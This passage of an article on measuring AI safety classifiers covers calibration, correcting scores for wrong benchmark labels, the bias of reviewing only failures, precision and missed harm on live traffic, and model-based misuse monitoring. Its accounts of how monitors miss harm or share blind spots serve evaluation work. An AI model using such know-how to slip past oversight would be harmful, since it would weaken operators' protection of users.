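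Calvi and colleagues had some advantage on a test of their own design, though they used a separate taxonomy and different language models to write the test items. Their intermediate results also show why F1 needs a baseline. On the validation set, about 62% of the correct answers were "yes", so a classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77%. The version of Shieldstral trained only on public data scored 61.1%, well below that baseline, but they present this score as evidence of generalisation. Adding the generated training data raised F1 to 84.4%, but the published figures imply that the model then wrongly answered "yes" to about half of the texts from related categories. Combining several trained versions into the final model cut that share to about 13% and raised F1 to 88.7%.

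### Confidence and calibration

Some operators use a classifier's score as well as its flag, for example to decide which items a person should review. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that labels given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Hu's six general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of this mismatch. The evaluator groups items by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in its group. The result was 0.127 for OLMo and 0.368 for Llama. OLMo had the lowest calibration error among the ranked models but missed more than half of the harmful items, so good calibration does not imply good detection.

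Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a classifier's probabilities. The evaluator converts the probability *p* that an item should be flagged to log-odds, *z* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides *z* by a single number, the temperature *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. For Gemma, the best temperature was about 6.2, which turns a confidence of 99% into 68%. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 for OLMo and 6.0 for Mistral, with the other models in between.

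The correction does not make any model better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, every decision stays the same, so Llama still flags 85% of harmless content. An operator who uses a different threshold has to convert it to keep the same decisions. With Gemma's temperature, a threshold of 0.90 on the original score becomes about 0.59 on the corrected one.

Temperature scaling also doesn't change how a model ranks items by confidence, and that ranking determines how much human review helps. When Hu set aside for review the half of the items with the lowest confidence, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it assigned high confidence to many of its wrong answers.

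Calibration on a test set may not carry over to live traffic. About half of Hu's items are harmful. Suppose a classifier that is calibrated on such a test set gives a message a 70% chance of being harmful. If only 1% of real messages are harmful, and harmful and harmless messages otherwise resemble those in the test set, a real message with the same score has about a 2.3% chance of being harmful.

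## Correcting scores for wrong labels

When an audit finds wrong reference labels, any score based on those labels is wrong too. The size and direction of the error depend on which labels are wrong and whether the classifier makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

### How wrong labels change a score

Let *v* be the share of items labelled harmful that are truly harmful, and *w* the share of items labelled harmless that are truly harmful. Perfect labels have *v* = 1 and *w* = 0. Let *R* be the classifier's true recall and *F* its true false positive rate.

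To measure recall, an evaluator counts the flags among items labelled harmful. A share *v* of these items is truly harmful, and the classifier flags a share *R* of them. The rest are harmless, and it flags a share *F* of those. Therefore:

measured recall = *vR* + (1 − *v*)*F*

The same reasoning for items labelled harmless gives:

measured false positive rate = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

Suppose *v* = 0.9, *w* = 0.05, *R* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.05. Measured recall is 0.81 + 0.005 = 81.5%, and the measured false positive rate is 0.045 + 0.0475 = 9.25%. The wrong labels lower measured recall by 8.5 points and nearly double the measured false positive rate.

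Both measured values are weighted averages of *R* and *F*, so for any classifier that flags harmful items more often than harmless ones, measured recall is too low and the measured false positive rate is too high. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) derives the same result for recall in medical testing. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of *v* and a measured false positive rate of *w*, which are 90% and 5% in this example.

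A low annotator error rate can make *v* very low when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are harmful, and annotators recognise all of them but also label 10% of the harmless items harmful. The harmful labels then include 100 correct ones and 90 wrong ones, so *v* is 100 / 190 and a perfect classifier has a measured recall of 53%. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues found this figure in simulated tests of medical imaging models, reported in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025). Their abstract gives the corresponding label accuracy for healthy patients as 95%, but the correct value is 90%, as stated in their results section.

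Wrong labels also affect the choice of threshold. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that flags 2% of the validation items labelled harmless, but 1% of those items are really harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them. Correct flags make up 0.9 of the 2 percentage points, so the true false positive rate is about 1.1%. The threshold is higher than the operator intended, so the classifier misses more harmful material.

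### Recovering the true rates

Solving the two equations for *R* and *F* gives:

*R* = [(1 − *w*) × measured recall − (1 − *v*) × measured false positive rate] / (*v* − *w*)

*F* = [*v* × measured false positive rate − *w* × measured recall] / (*v* − *w*)

With the measured values of 81.5% and 9.25%, the first formula gives (0.95 × 0.815 − 0.1 × 0.0925) / 0.85 = 0.9, and the second gives (0.9 × 0.0925 − 0.05 × 0.815) / 0.85 = 0.05. Both results match the true rates.

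The formulas require *v* to be greater than *w*. If they were equal, the items labelled harmful and those labelled harmless would contain the same mix of truly harmful and harmless items, and the labels could not be used to evaluate the classifier. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013), which studies how to train classifiers on wrong labels, states the same condition by requiring the error shares of the two groups, 1 − *v* and *w*, to add up to less than 1.

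An evaluator can estimate *v* and *w* by auditing a random sample from each label group, but any error in the estimates carries over to the corrected score. If an audit of 100 harmful labels finds ten wrong, the 95% interval for *v* is about 82% to 95%. Even if the evaluator knew *w* exactly, corrected recall in the example above would range from about 98% when *v* is 82% to 85% when *v* is 95%. A corrected recall above 100% or a negative corrected false positive rate is a sign that the estimates are poor or that the method's assumptions do not hold.

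The correction also magnifies chance variation when *v* and *w* are close. With *v* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.4, each point of error in measured recall becomes three points in corrected recall. The same problem arises when a language model judges whether answers are right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the share of answers marked right with a similar formula, which divides by the judge's accuracy on right answers plus its accuracy on wrong ones, minus 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small.

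### When the classifier shares the annotators' mistakes

The equations assume conditional independence, which means that label errors are unrelated to classifier errors among items with the same true label. For example, the classifier must be equally likely to flag harmless items that annotators labelled correctly and harmless items that they labelled harmful.

The assumption often fails because some items are hard for both annotators and classifiers. It is especially doubtful when the classifier was trained on labels made by the same annotators, or under the same rules, as the test labels. If those annotators treat every mention of a drug as harmful, the classifier will probably learn to do so too, and the test will count these false positives as correct.

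The table compares two classifiers on 4,000 items with *v* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.05. The first makes errors unrelated to the label errors, while the second usually repeats the label errors.

| | Items | Flagged, unrelated errors | Flagged, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful, truly harmful | 1,800 | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| Labelled harmful, truly harmless | 200 | 10 | 180 |
| Labelled harmless, truly harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
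| Labelled harmless, truly harmless | 1,900 | 95 | 95 |
| **Measured recall; false positive rate** | | 81.5%; 9.25% | 90.0%; 5.25% |
| **Corrected by the formulas** | | 90.0%; 5.0% | 100.0%; 0.3% |
| **True values** | | 90.0%; 5.0% | 85.8%; 13.1% |

The second classifier is worse but gets better measured scores. The correction then raises those scores further, because it assumes that the wrong labels lowered them when they actually raised them. An evaluator can check the audited items for this problem. If the classifier flags most of the harmless items that annotators mislabelled but few of the other harmless items, the formulas do not apply.

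*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that handle images and text, makes a similar distinction. Random label swaps could only have shrunk the gap it measured between two scores, but errors that depend on the model's score could have enlarged it.

Chavoshi and colleagues calculated how much measured recall can change depending on how a model's errors overlap with errors in the labels. In one of their examples, 30% of 10,000 cases are positive, the labels are correct for 90% of both positive and negative cases, and the model is correct for 80% of both, so its true recall is 80%. Measured recall would be 67.6% if the errors were unrelated, 61.8% if the model's positive results overlapped as little as possible with the positive labels, and 91.2% if they overlapped as much as possible. Chavoshi and colleagues report 81.6% for the last case, apparently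 because they divided by the model's 3,800 positive results instead of the 3,400 positive labels. Label error rates alone are therefore not enough to determine whether measured recall is too high or too low.

Inflated recall also occurs in practice. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) reanalysed published studies of a medical test without assuming unrelated errors, and concluded that the measured sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was higher than the true sensitivity.

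Language models often make the same mistakes, which matters when one model labels the test items for another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers served as the answer key, models less accurate than that model scored too high, especially those from the same company as it, and more accurate models scored too low.

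In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a similar overlap in grading tasks such as marking essays and chatbot replies. They compared language models with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models' verdicts matched Jev's 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been unrelated. Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. Neither study tested safety classifiers, but both suggest that using a different type of model, or one from another company, does not ensure unrelated errors.

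### Why reviewing only the failures raises the score

Developers who suspect that a benchmark's labels are wrong tend to start by checking the items where the classifier disagreed with the label. This finds many label errors, but checking those items alone cannot give a fair corrected score.

Suppose a classifier agrees with the labels on 900 of 1,000 items. Reviewers examine the 100 disagreements and find that the label was wrong in 60 of them. The developer counts the classifier as correct on those 60 and reports an accuracy of 96% instead of 90%. But nobody has checked the 900 agreements. If the label and the classifier are both wrong on 36 of them, the classifier is right on 864 + 60 = 924 items, and its true accuracy is 92.4%.

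Reviewing only a classifier's failures cannot lower its score, even if the reviewers are always right, because its successes are never rechecked. Suppose a classifier agrees with 900 of 1,000 labels, and reviewers find that the label was wrong in 60 of the 100 disagreements. The revised score is 96%. But if the classifier and the label were both wrong in more than 60 of the 900 agreements, the classifier's true accuracy is below the original 90%.

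Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA, the US medical regulator, advises against it in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests and gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A definitive test shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, so the revised agreement is 219 / 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven other patients, so the new test's true accuracy is 212 / 220, or 96.4%.

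The effect on recall is worse in this example. The new test detects 86.3% of the patients who have the condition. Measured against the older test, its recall appears to be 90.9%, and the revision raises this to 97.8%, further from the true value. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. With the nine disagreements here, it would rise to about 98% on average.

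Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) point out in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that a revised score can be closer to the truth than the original. If only ten of the 900 agreements in the earlier example were wrong, true accuracy would be 95%, closer to the revised 96% than to the original 90%. But nobody can know which score is closer without checking some of the agreements.

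### The HaloGuard adjudication

In the review mentioned earlier, published in July 2026, HaloGuard 1.0's developers examined 1,420 apparent failures from two rounds of testing on English benchmarks. They judged each one against the constitution, HaloGuard's own written policy, and classified 731 as benchmark errors, 648 as classifier errors and 41 as too ambiguous to decide. They attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms.

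The developers then recalculated the scores, changing only the labels they had judged wrong:

| | F1 | False positive rate | Share of harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, original | 90.9% | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| Smaller model, revised | 95.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Larger model, original | 92.1% | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Larger model, revised | 95.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% |

The larger model's original figures are uncertain because another table in *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its false positive rate as 4.7% and its miss rate as 7.7%.

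Many of the benchmark labels are probably wrong. For example, one marks a request for a plan for world domination as harmful, a label few people would defend. The developers also counted almost all of the false alarms as genuine errors, so they did not excuse every failure. They attribute the difference between 77% and 3% to benchmark annotators, who they say tend to label borderline prompts harmful.

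A lenient policy would produce the same pattern. A reviewer who considers most borderline prompts harmless will side with the classifier when it passed a prompt labeled harmful, and with the benchmark when the classifier flagged a prompt labeled harmless. The published percentages imply about 930 misses and 490 false alarms, and the reviewers judged the prompt harmless in roughly four-fifths of these 1,420 cases. Other examples of supposed benchmark errors include a joke about men, a comedy routine about women and a question in Spanish about "stalking" someone's Facebook photos. Under a policy that forbids demeaning stereotypes or help with stalking, these could reasonably count as harmful. Some of the 731 "errors" may therefore be differences between two policies.

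*HaloGuard 1.0* does not identify the reviewers or report how many there were or whether they were people or models. It also does not mention hiding the classifier's answers from them. Hiding the answers would have achieved little, because a reviewer who sees the benchmark's label and knows that every item was scored as a failure can tell that the classifier gave the opposite answer.

The developers call their revised scores conservative because they did not review every failure and counted the ambiguous cases as errors. In one of the two rounds, they reviewed 63% of the false alarms and 74% of the misses. Reviewing the remaining failures could have raised the scores further. But the developers did not review any cases where the classifier agreed with the label, and doing so could have lowered the scores.

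HaloGuard's own explanation is a reason to expect wrong labels even where the classifier agrees with them. If annotators over-label borderline prompts as harmful, the classifier has probably flagged some of those prompts too. The benchmark counts these flags as correct, but they are false alarms under HaloGuard's policy.

For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 items labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, and the smaller model's original error rates apply. It misses 95 items and raises 43 false alarms. Correcting the labels on these failures in the reported proportions would give a miss rate of about 2.4% and a false positive rate of about 3.9%. If 5% of the 905 "harmful" labels that matched the model's output were also wrong, the miss rate would hardly change, but the false positive rate would double to about 7.8%. The 5% is an assumption, and a modest random check of those labels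 would have provided an estimate.

Shared errors are also plausible because HaloGuard's training data drew on the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both versions of the Aegis dataset, which come from the same sources as four of the seven benchmarks. The developers excluded the test portions and say they used the imported prompts for realistic wording and difficult examples, not to set the policy. This reduces the risk, but the classifier may still have learned some of the benchmarks' labelling habits.

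The revised scores are not comparable with other classifiers' published scores either. HaloGuard's closest rival has an average F1 of 87.0% on the original labels. Some of its counted errors may be due to the same wrong labels, but the developers did not recalculate its score. The fair comparison is between the original scores, where the smaller HaloGuard model leads by 3.9 points.

### Checking agreements as well as failures

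To correct the accuracy in the 1,000-item example, an evaluator could review all 100 failures and a random 225 of the 900 agreements. If nine of the 225 have wrong labels, an estimated 4% of all the agreements do, or 36 items. Combined with the results from the failures, this gives a corrected accuracy of 92.4%. With a sample of this size, the true accuracy could be from about 90% to 94%.

Agreements can contain many errors even when their error rate is low. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to find suspicious labels in language model benchmarks. Of the suspicious items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. In a benchmark with 900 unsuspicious items, 3% would be 27 items.

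Estimating recall and the false positive rate requires a separate sample from each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Hawkins and colleagues explain the method with an invented medical example, which the table restates for a safety classifier. Reviewers check 200 random items from each cell. The evaluator then estimates the number of harmful items in each cell by multiplying the share found harmful by the total number of items in that cell.

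| Classifier and label | Items | Harmful among 200 checked | Estimated harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled harmful | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Flagged, labelled harmless | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged, labelled harmful | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Not flagged, labelled harmless | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The original labels give a recall of 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%. The corrected estimate is (1,710 + 240) / 2,040, or 95.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Reviewing only the disagreements would have given an estimate of 98.6%. The corrected false positive rate is about 47%, down from a measured 60%.

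This method works even when the classifier's errors are related to the label errors, because reviewers check the items on which both could be wrong. It assumes that the reviewers are right, and it requires new checks for each classifier, since each one agrees with the labels on different items. The *v* and *w* formulas need only one audit of the labels, which an evaluator can reuse for any classifier, but they are reliable only when the errors are unrelated. The extra checks are worthwhile for a classifier trained on similar labels, because its errors may be related to the label errors.

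The reviewers should see agreements and failures mixed together, with the label and the classifier's answer hidden, to avoid the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured.

Outside reviewers are preferable because a developer gains from every failure that turns out to be a label error. To find mistakes in a benchmark, reviewers should use the benchmark's own policy, if it has one. To find out how well a classifier would serve a particular operator, they should use the operator's policy and describe the changed labels as policy differences. Items that neither policy settles can be counted separately, with the score calculated both ways.

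The evaluator should publish the original and corrected scores together, along with the number of items checked in each cell. If only the disagreements have been checked, the evaluator should report the results of that check separately and leave the original scores unchanged. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a medical test, did this when a third test supported the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements. A developer who has corrected a benchmark's labels can also release the corrected labels, so that others can check the changes and rescore every classifier on the same labels.

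## Estimating errors on live traffic

A corrected test score describes only the test set. An operator running a classifier on real messages also needs to know what share of its flags are correct and how much harm it misses. Both depend on how common harm is in the traffic, and the missed harm is in messages nobody has reviewed.

### Why precision falls when harm is rare

Suppose the classifier from the first section, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% are harmful.

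| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

800 of the 50,750 flags are correct, a precision of about 1.6%. The same classifier had a precision of 64% when a tenth of the items were harmful, and its precision would be 94% if half were.

If *π* is the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then:

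precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

When harm is rare, *F* matters much more than *R*. In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 13.8%. For half the flags to be correct, *F* would have to be about 0.08%. A test with 900 harmless items is too small to demonstrate such a low rate. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could be 0.3%, and its precision on this traffic could be as low as 19%.

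A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test can still be wrong about most of what it flags on live traffic. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) reports that a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of such queries in tests and raised no false alarms. Anthropic used synthetic prompts for these tests. If 300 of them were harmless (an assumed number), the true false positive rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if one real conversation in 100,000 were about building a weapon, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

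Low precision is tolerable when a flag only triggers a second check. The system in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends the flagged ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. In the example above, a second classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% on the 50,750 flagged messages would keep 720 correct flags and 999 false ones. Precision would rise from 1.6% to 42%, but overall recall would fall to 72%, because the second classifier would miss 80 harmful messages in addition to the 200 that the first one missed.

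The number of flags is also a poor measure of how much harm there is. Here the classifier flags 5.1% of messages although only 0.1% are harmful. In principle, an evaluator can correct for this:

*π* = (share flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

But when harm is rare, a small error in *F* makes the estimate badly wrong. If *F* is 5% and an evaluator uses 4.9%, the estimated prevalence is 0.23%, more than twice the true value. Using 5.1% gives a negative estimate.

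### Estimating missed harm

The misses are among the 949,250 unflagged messages. To estimate how many there are, reviewers can check a random sample of these.

Suppose they check 3,000 unflagged messages and find none harmful. If a share *p* of all such messages is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. This bound puts the whole 5% error probability on one side, unlike the exact intervals used for label audits.

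At a rate of 0.1%, the classifier would have missed about 950 harmful messages among the 949,250. With 800 correct flags, its recall could be as low as 800 / 1,750, or about 46%. A classifier could therefore miss more than half of the harmful messages even when a sample of 3,000 contains no misses.

In this example, with 200 misses among the unflagged messages, reviewers would find none in their sample 53% of the time. If they found one, they would estimate 316 misses and a recall of 72%, with a 95% interval for recall from about 31% to 99%. To estimate the number of misses to within 50, they would need to check almost 300,000 messages.

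The count of 800 correct flags is also an estimate, unless reviewers check every flag. A random sample of 1,000 flags would contain about 16 correct ones, which is compatible with 470 to 1,300 correct flags in total. An interval for recall has to account for the uncertainty in both estimates.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless messages harmful, a sample of 3,000 unflagged messages will contain about three of these false alarms and, on average, 0.6 messages that are actually harmful. The estimated number of misses would rise from 200 to about 1,150. A senior reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss before anyone scales the count up to all unflagged traffic. Reviewers can also overlook harm. If they recognise only 80% of it and find none in a sample of 3,000, the upper bound on the harmful share of unflagged messages is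 about 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

The overlap between two detectors can also be used to estimate recall. If their errors are unrelated, the share of one detector's catches that the other also caught estimates the other's recall. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test that used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, with a model grader judging which images violated the policy. In standard mode, a check on the image caught 598 violating images and a check on the prompt caught 529, with 469 caught by both. The overlap implies a total of 598 × 529 / 469, or about 675 violating images, of which both checks missed 17. The grader's labels give a total of 685, of which both checks missed 27. In the slower "thinking" mode, the method gives 52 misses and the grader's labels give 58.

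The overlap method underestimated the number of misses both times, as it will whenever two detectors tend to miss the same items. Its estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, unless there is good reason to think the two detectors' errors are unrelated.

The same tests show that lower recall need not mean more harm. The two checks together caught 96.1% of violating images in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. But thinking mode generated far fewer violating images, so those that got past both checks made up about the same share of all images, at 0.9% and 0.8%. OpenAI warns that neither result represents ordinary traffic, because the prompts were adversarial.

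### Oversampling suspicious messages

Most randomly chosen messages are plainly harmless, so reviewers can find more misses by checking extra messages that look suspicious, such as those that scored just below the threshold, that another classifier flagged or that users reported. As in a label audit, the evaluator then weights each message by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Suppose 10,000 of the 949,250 unflagged messages look suspicious. Reviewers check 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 939,250. They find 30 harmful messages among the 2,000 and none among the 1,000.

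| Group | Messages | Checked | Harmful | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Other | 939,250 | 1,000 | 0 | 939.25 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 150 misses, which implies a recall of about 84%.

The reviewers now have 30 misses to study and good evidence that the classifier missed at least 100 messages. However, their upper limit on the number of misses is higher than it was with the simple random sample. Finding no harmful messages in a sample of 1,000 from the second group is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3% in that group, or about 2,800 misses. One harmful message in that sample would have added 939 to the estimated number of misses and cut estimated recall to 42%.

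Reviewers should therefore not spend most of their time on the suspicious group just because they find more misses there. If that group holds 150 of the 200 misses, the allocation rule described earlier, which multiplies each group's size by its standard deviation, assigns about 2,550 of the 3,000 checks to the other group. The standard error is then about 150 misses, compared with 250 for a simple random sample. The gain would be larger if the suspicious group contained nearly all the misses.

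Searching for very rare and very serious misuse is harder still. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search past conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately test a model's safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

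Those readings cover only a small part of the possible misuse. About 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, and even if 30 of them show no real misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could still contain it. This matters because Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have obtained a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Reading flagged transcripts also gives no estimate of what Sonnet 5 missed. Random sampling would help little, because even if 30,000 sampled conversations were all clean, some 13,000 of the 133 million could still be harmful.

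A more practical check is to add transcripts that experts already know to be harmful, such as red-teaming transcripts about biology, to the traffic being searched and count how many the model flags. This would overestimate how much real misuse the search catches if that misuse is subtler than the planted examples, but it would still show whether the search misses obvious cases.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

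On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Model cards describe a model's training, performance and limits. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI's is the first for a classifier of this kind. ROOST has an interest in the product because it integrated the classifier into one of its free moderation tools at launch.

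OpenAI built and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material. The card reports offline and online evaluations separately. The offline evaluation used photographs and AI-generated images that were kept out of training, and compared performance by estimated age, race and sex.

The online evaluation used images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to show abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

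These are two ways of stating one result. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total number of flags falls to 52% of its earlier level, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. Reviewers benefit because they look at far fewer harmless images. But the comparison doesn't show whether precision roughly doubled from 1% to 2% or from 45% to 90%, which an organisation needs to know when planning its review team. It doesn't give recall either, because it leaves out abusive images that both tools missed.

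The card also explains why precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on held-out images. A lower prevalence of harmful images is enough to cause a difference. The kind of harmless images also matters, since a site full of family photographs will produce different false positives from one full of product pictures.

Three early users of the classifier reported results that are not comparable with one another:

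- Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is precision at a high threshold, and it would be lower if fal also counted less confident flags.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This measures how often the company took action, which may differ from how often the flag was correct.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This is recall for one kind of material, and it gives no information about false positives.

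Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* but pointed out a serious disparity. The classifier flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images of Black children and 9.7% to 15.5% of those of the other groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier is about two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of children in the other groups.

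Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the gap and should now investigate its causes and show improvement. They expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers, but nobody can check because those companies do not publish model cards. They also point out that US racial categories are a poor measure of appearance and may therefore hide the visual differences that cause the errors. One of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, but the gap comes from OpenAI's own figures.

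The online comparison could not have revealed this gap, because a new tool can find as many abusive images as the old one while both miss a disproportionate number of those showing Black children. Reviewers who look only at flagged images will see too few images of Black children to notice the gap.

The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which are hard to create because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. Without such benchmarks, a platform cannot easily tell whether another classifier would have done better on the same images.

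ROOST warns that as more organisations adopt better detection tools, the number of reports in official statistics may rise even if the amount of abuse does not. Hotline reports measure detection and reporting, so a rise in them is weak evidence that abuse is increasing.

### When another classifier supplies the reference labels

Human review of live traffic is slow, so some evaluators instead compare a low-compute classifier with a stronger one. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Anthropic's Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this for a method in which Claude checks its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation contained a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence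 explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write the short assessment.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority. The false positive rate was 1%.

The 78% is easy to mistake for recall, but it is a share of the stronger classifier's flags, some of which may be wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 truly harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier catches 800 of them and also flags 200 harmless ones. A cheaper classifier could match 780 of these 1,000 flags in several ways:

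| Correct flags it repeats, of 800 | Wrong flags it repeats, of 200 | Missed harm it finds, of 200 | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 200 | 0 | 58% |
| 624 | 156 | 0 | 62% |
| 624 | 156 | 156 | 78% |
| 780 | 0 | 200 | 98% |

An evaluator who used the stronger classifier's labels would report 78% in all four cases.

The first two rows deserve particular attention because of how Anthropic trained the system. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced example assessments for Claude to learn from, and that later training rewarded Claude for priority scores close to the stronger model's. Claude is therefore likely to share that model's blind spots. If the same model or a close relative also supplies the reference labels, the evaluation cannot detect those blind spots.

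The report also describes a test in which recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and recall in the missing category hardly fell. These results suggest that larger models apply a general understanding of harm. But Kim and colleagues found that larger models agree more with one another on multiple-choice questions, so if these results were also measured against a stronger model's labels, part of the improvement may come from such agreement.

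The estimated false positive rate may be too high, because some apparent false positives may be harm that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. An evaluation that treats the stronger classifier as always right would count such discoveries as false positives.

Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false flags. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others, so only 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. Anthropic deals with this partly by grouping flags. According to Phoenix, it groups them by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team.

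Grouping flags by account works well if false positives are scattered at random. An innocent user with 20 conversations a day and a 1% chance of a false flag in each would get three or more flags on about one day in a thousand. But false positives often cluster in particular accounts. A security tester who discusses attacks all day may get several flags every day, so an evaluator should measure false positives by account as well as by conversation.

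Asking the reference model several times does not correct shared mistakes. The grader for ChatGPT Images 2.0 judged each image ten times and used the consensus. This removes much of the random variation, but if the grader consistently misreads one kind of image, all ten judgements will probably be wrong.

People can check a stand-in with the four-cell sampling described earlier, using the stronger classifier's flags as the labels. Where harm is rare, the estimate will be least precise for conversations that neither classifier flagged. Without this check, the 78% can only be accurately described as agreement with the stronger classifier's flags.

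### A comparison on Polish user prompts

*Bielik Guard* compares classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. Two annotators judged each prompt that any classifier had flagged, applying each classifier's taxonomy separately, and a third settled disagreements. The counts in the table are the published rates multiplied by 3,000.

| Classifier | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
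|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 77.65% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B v1.1 | 89 | 67 | 75.28% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.36% |
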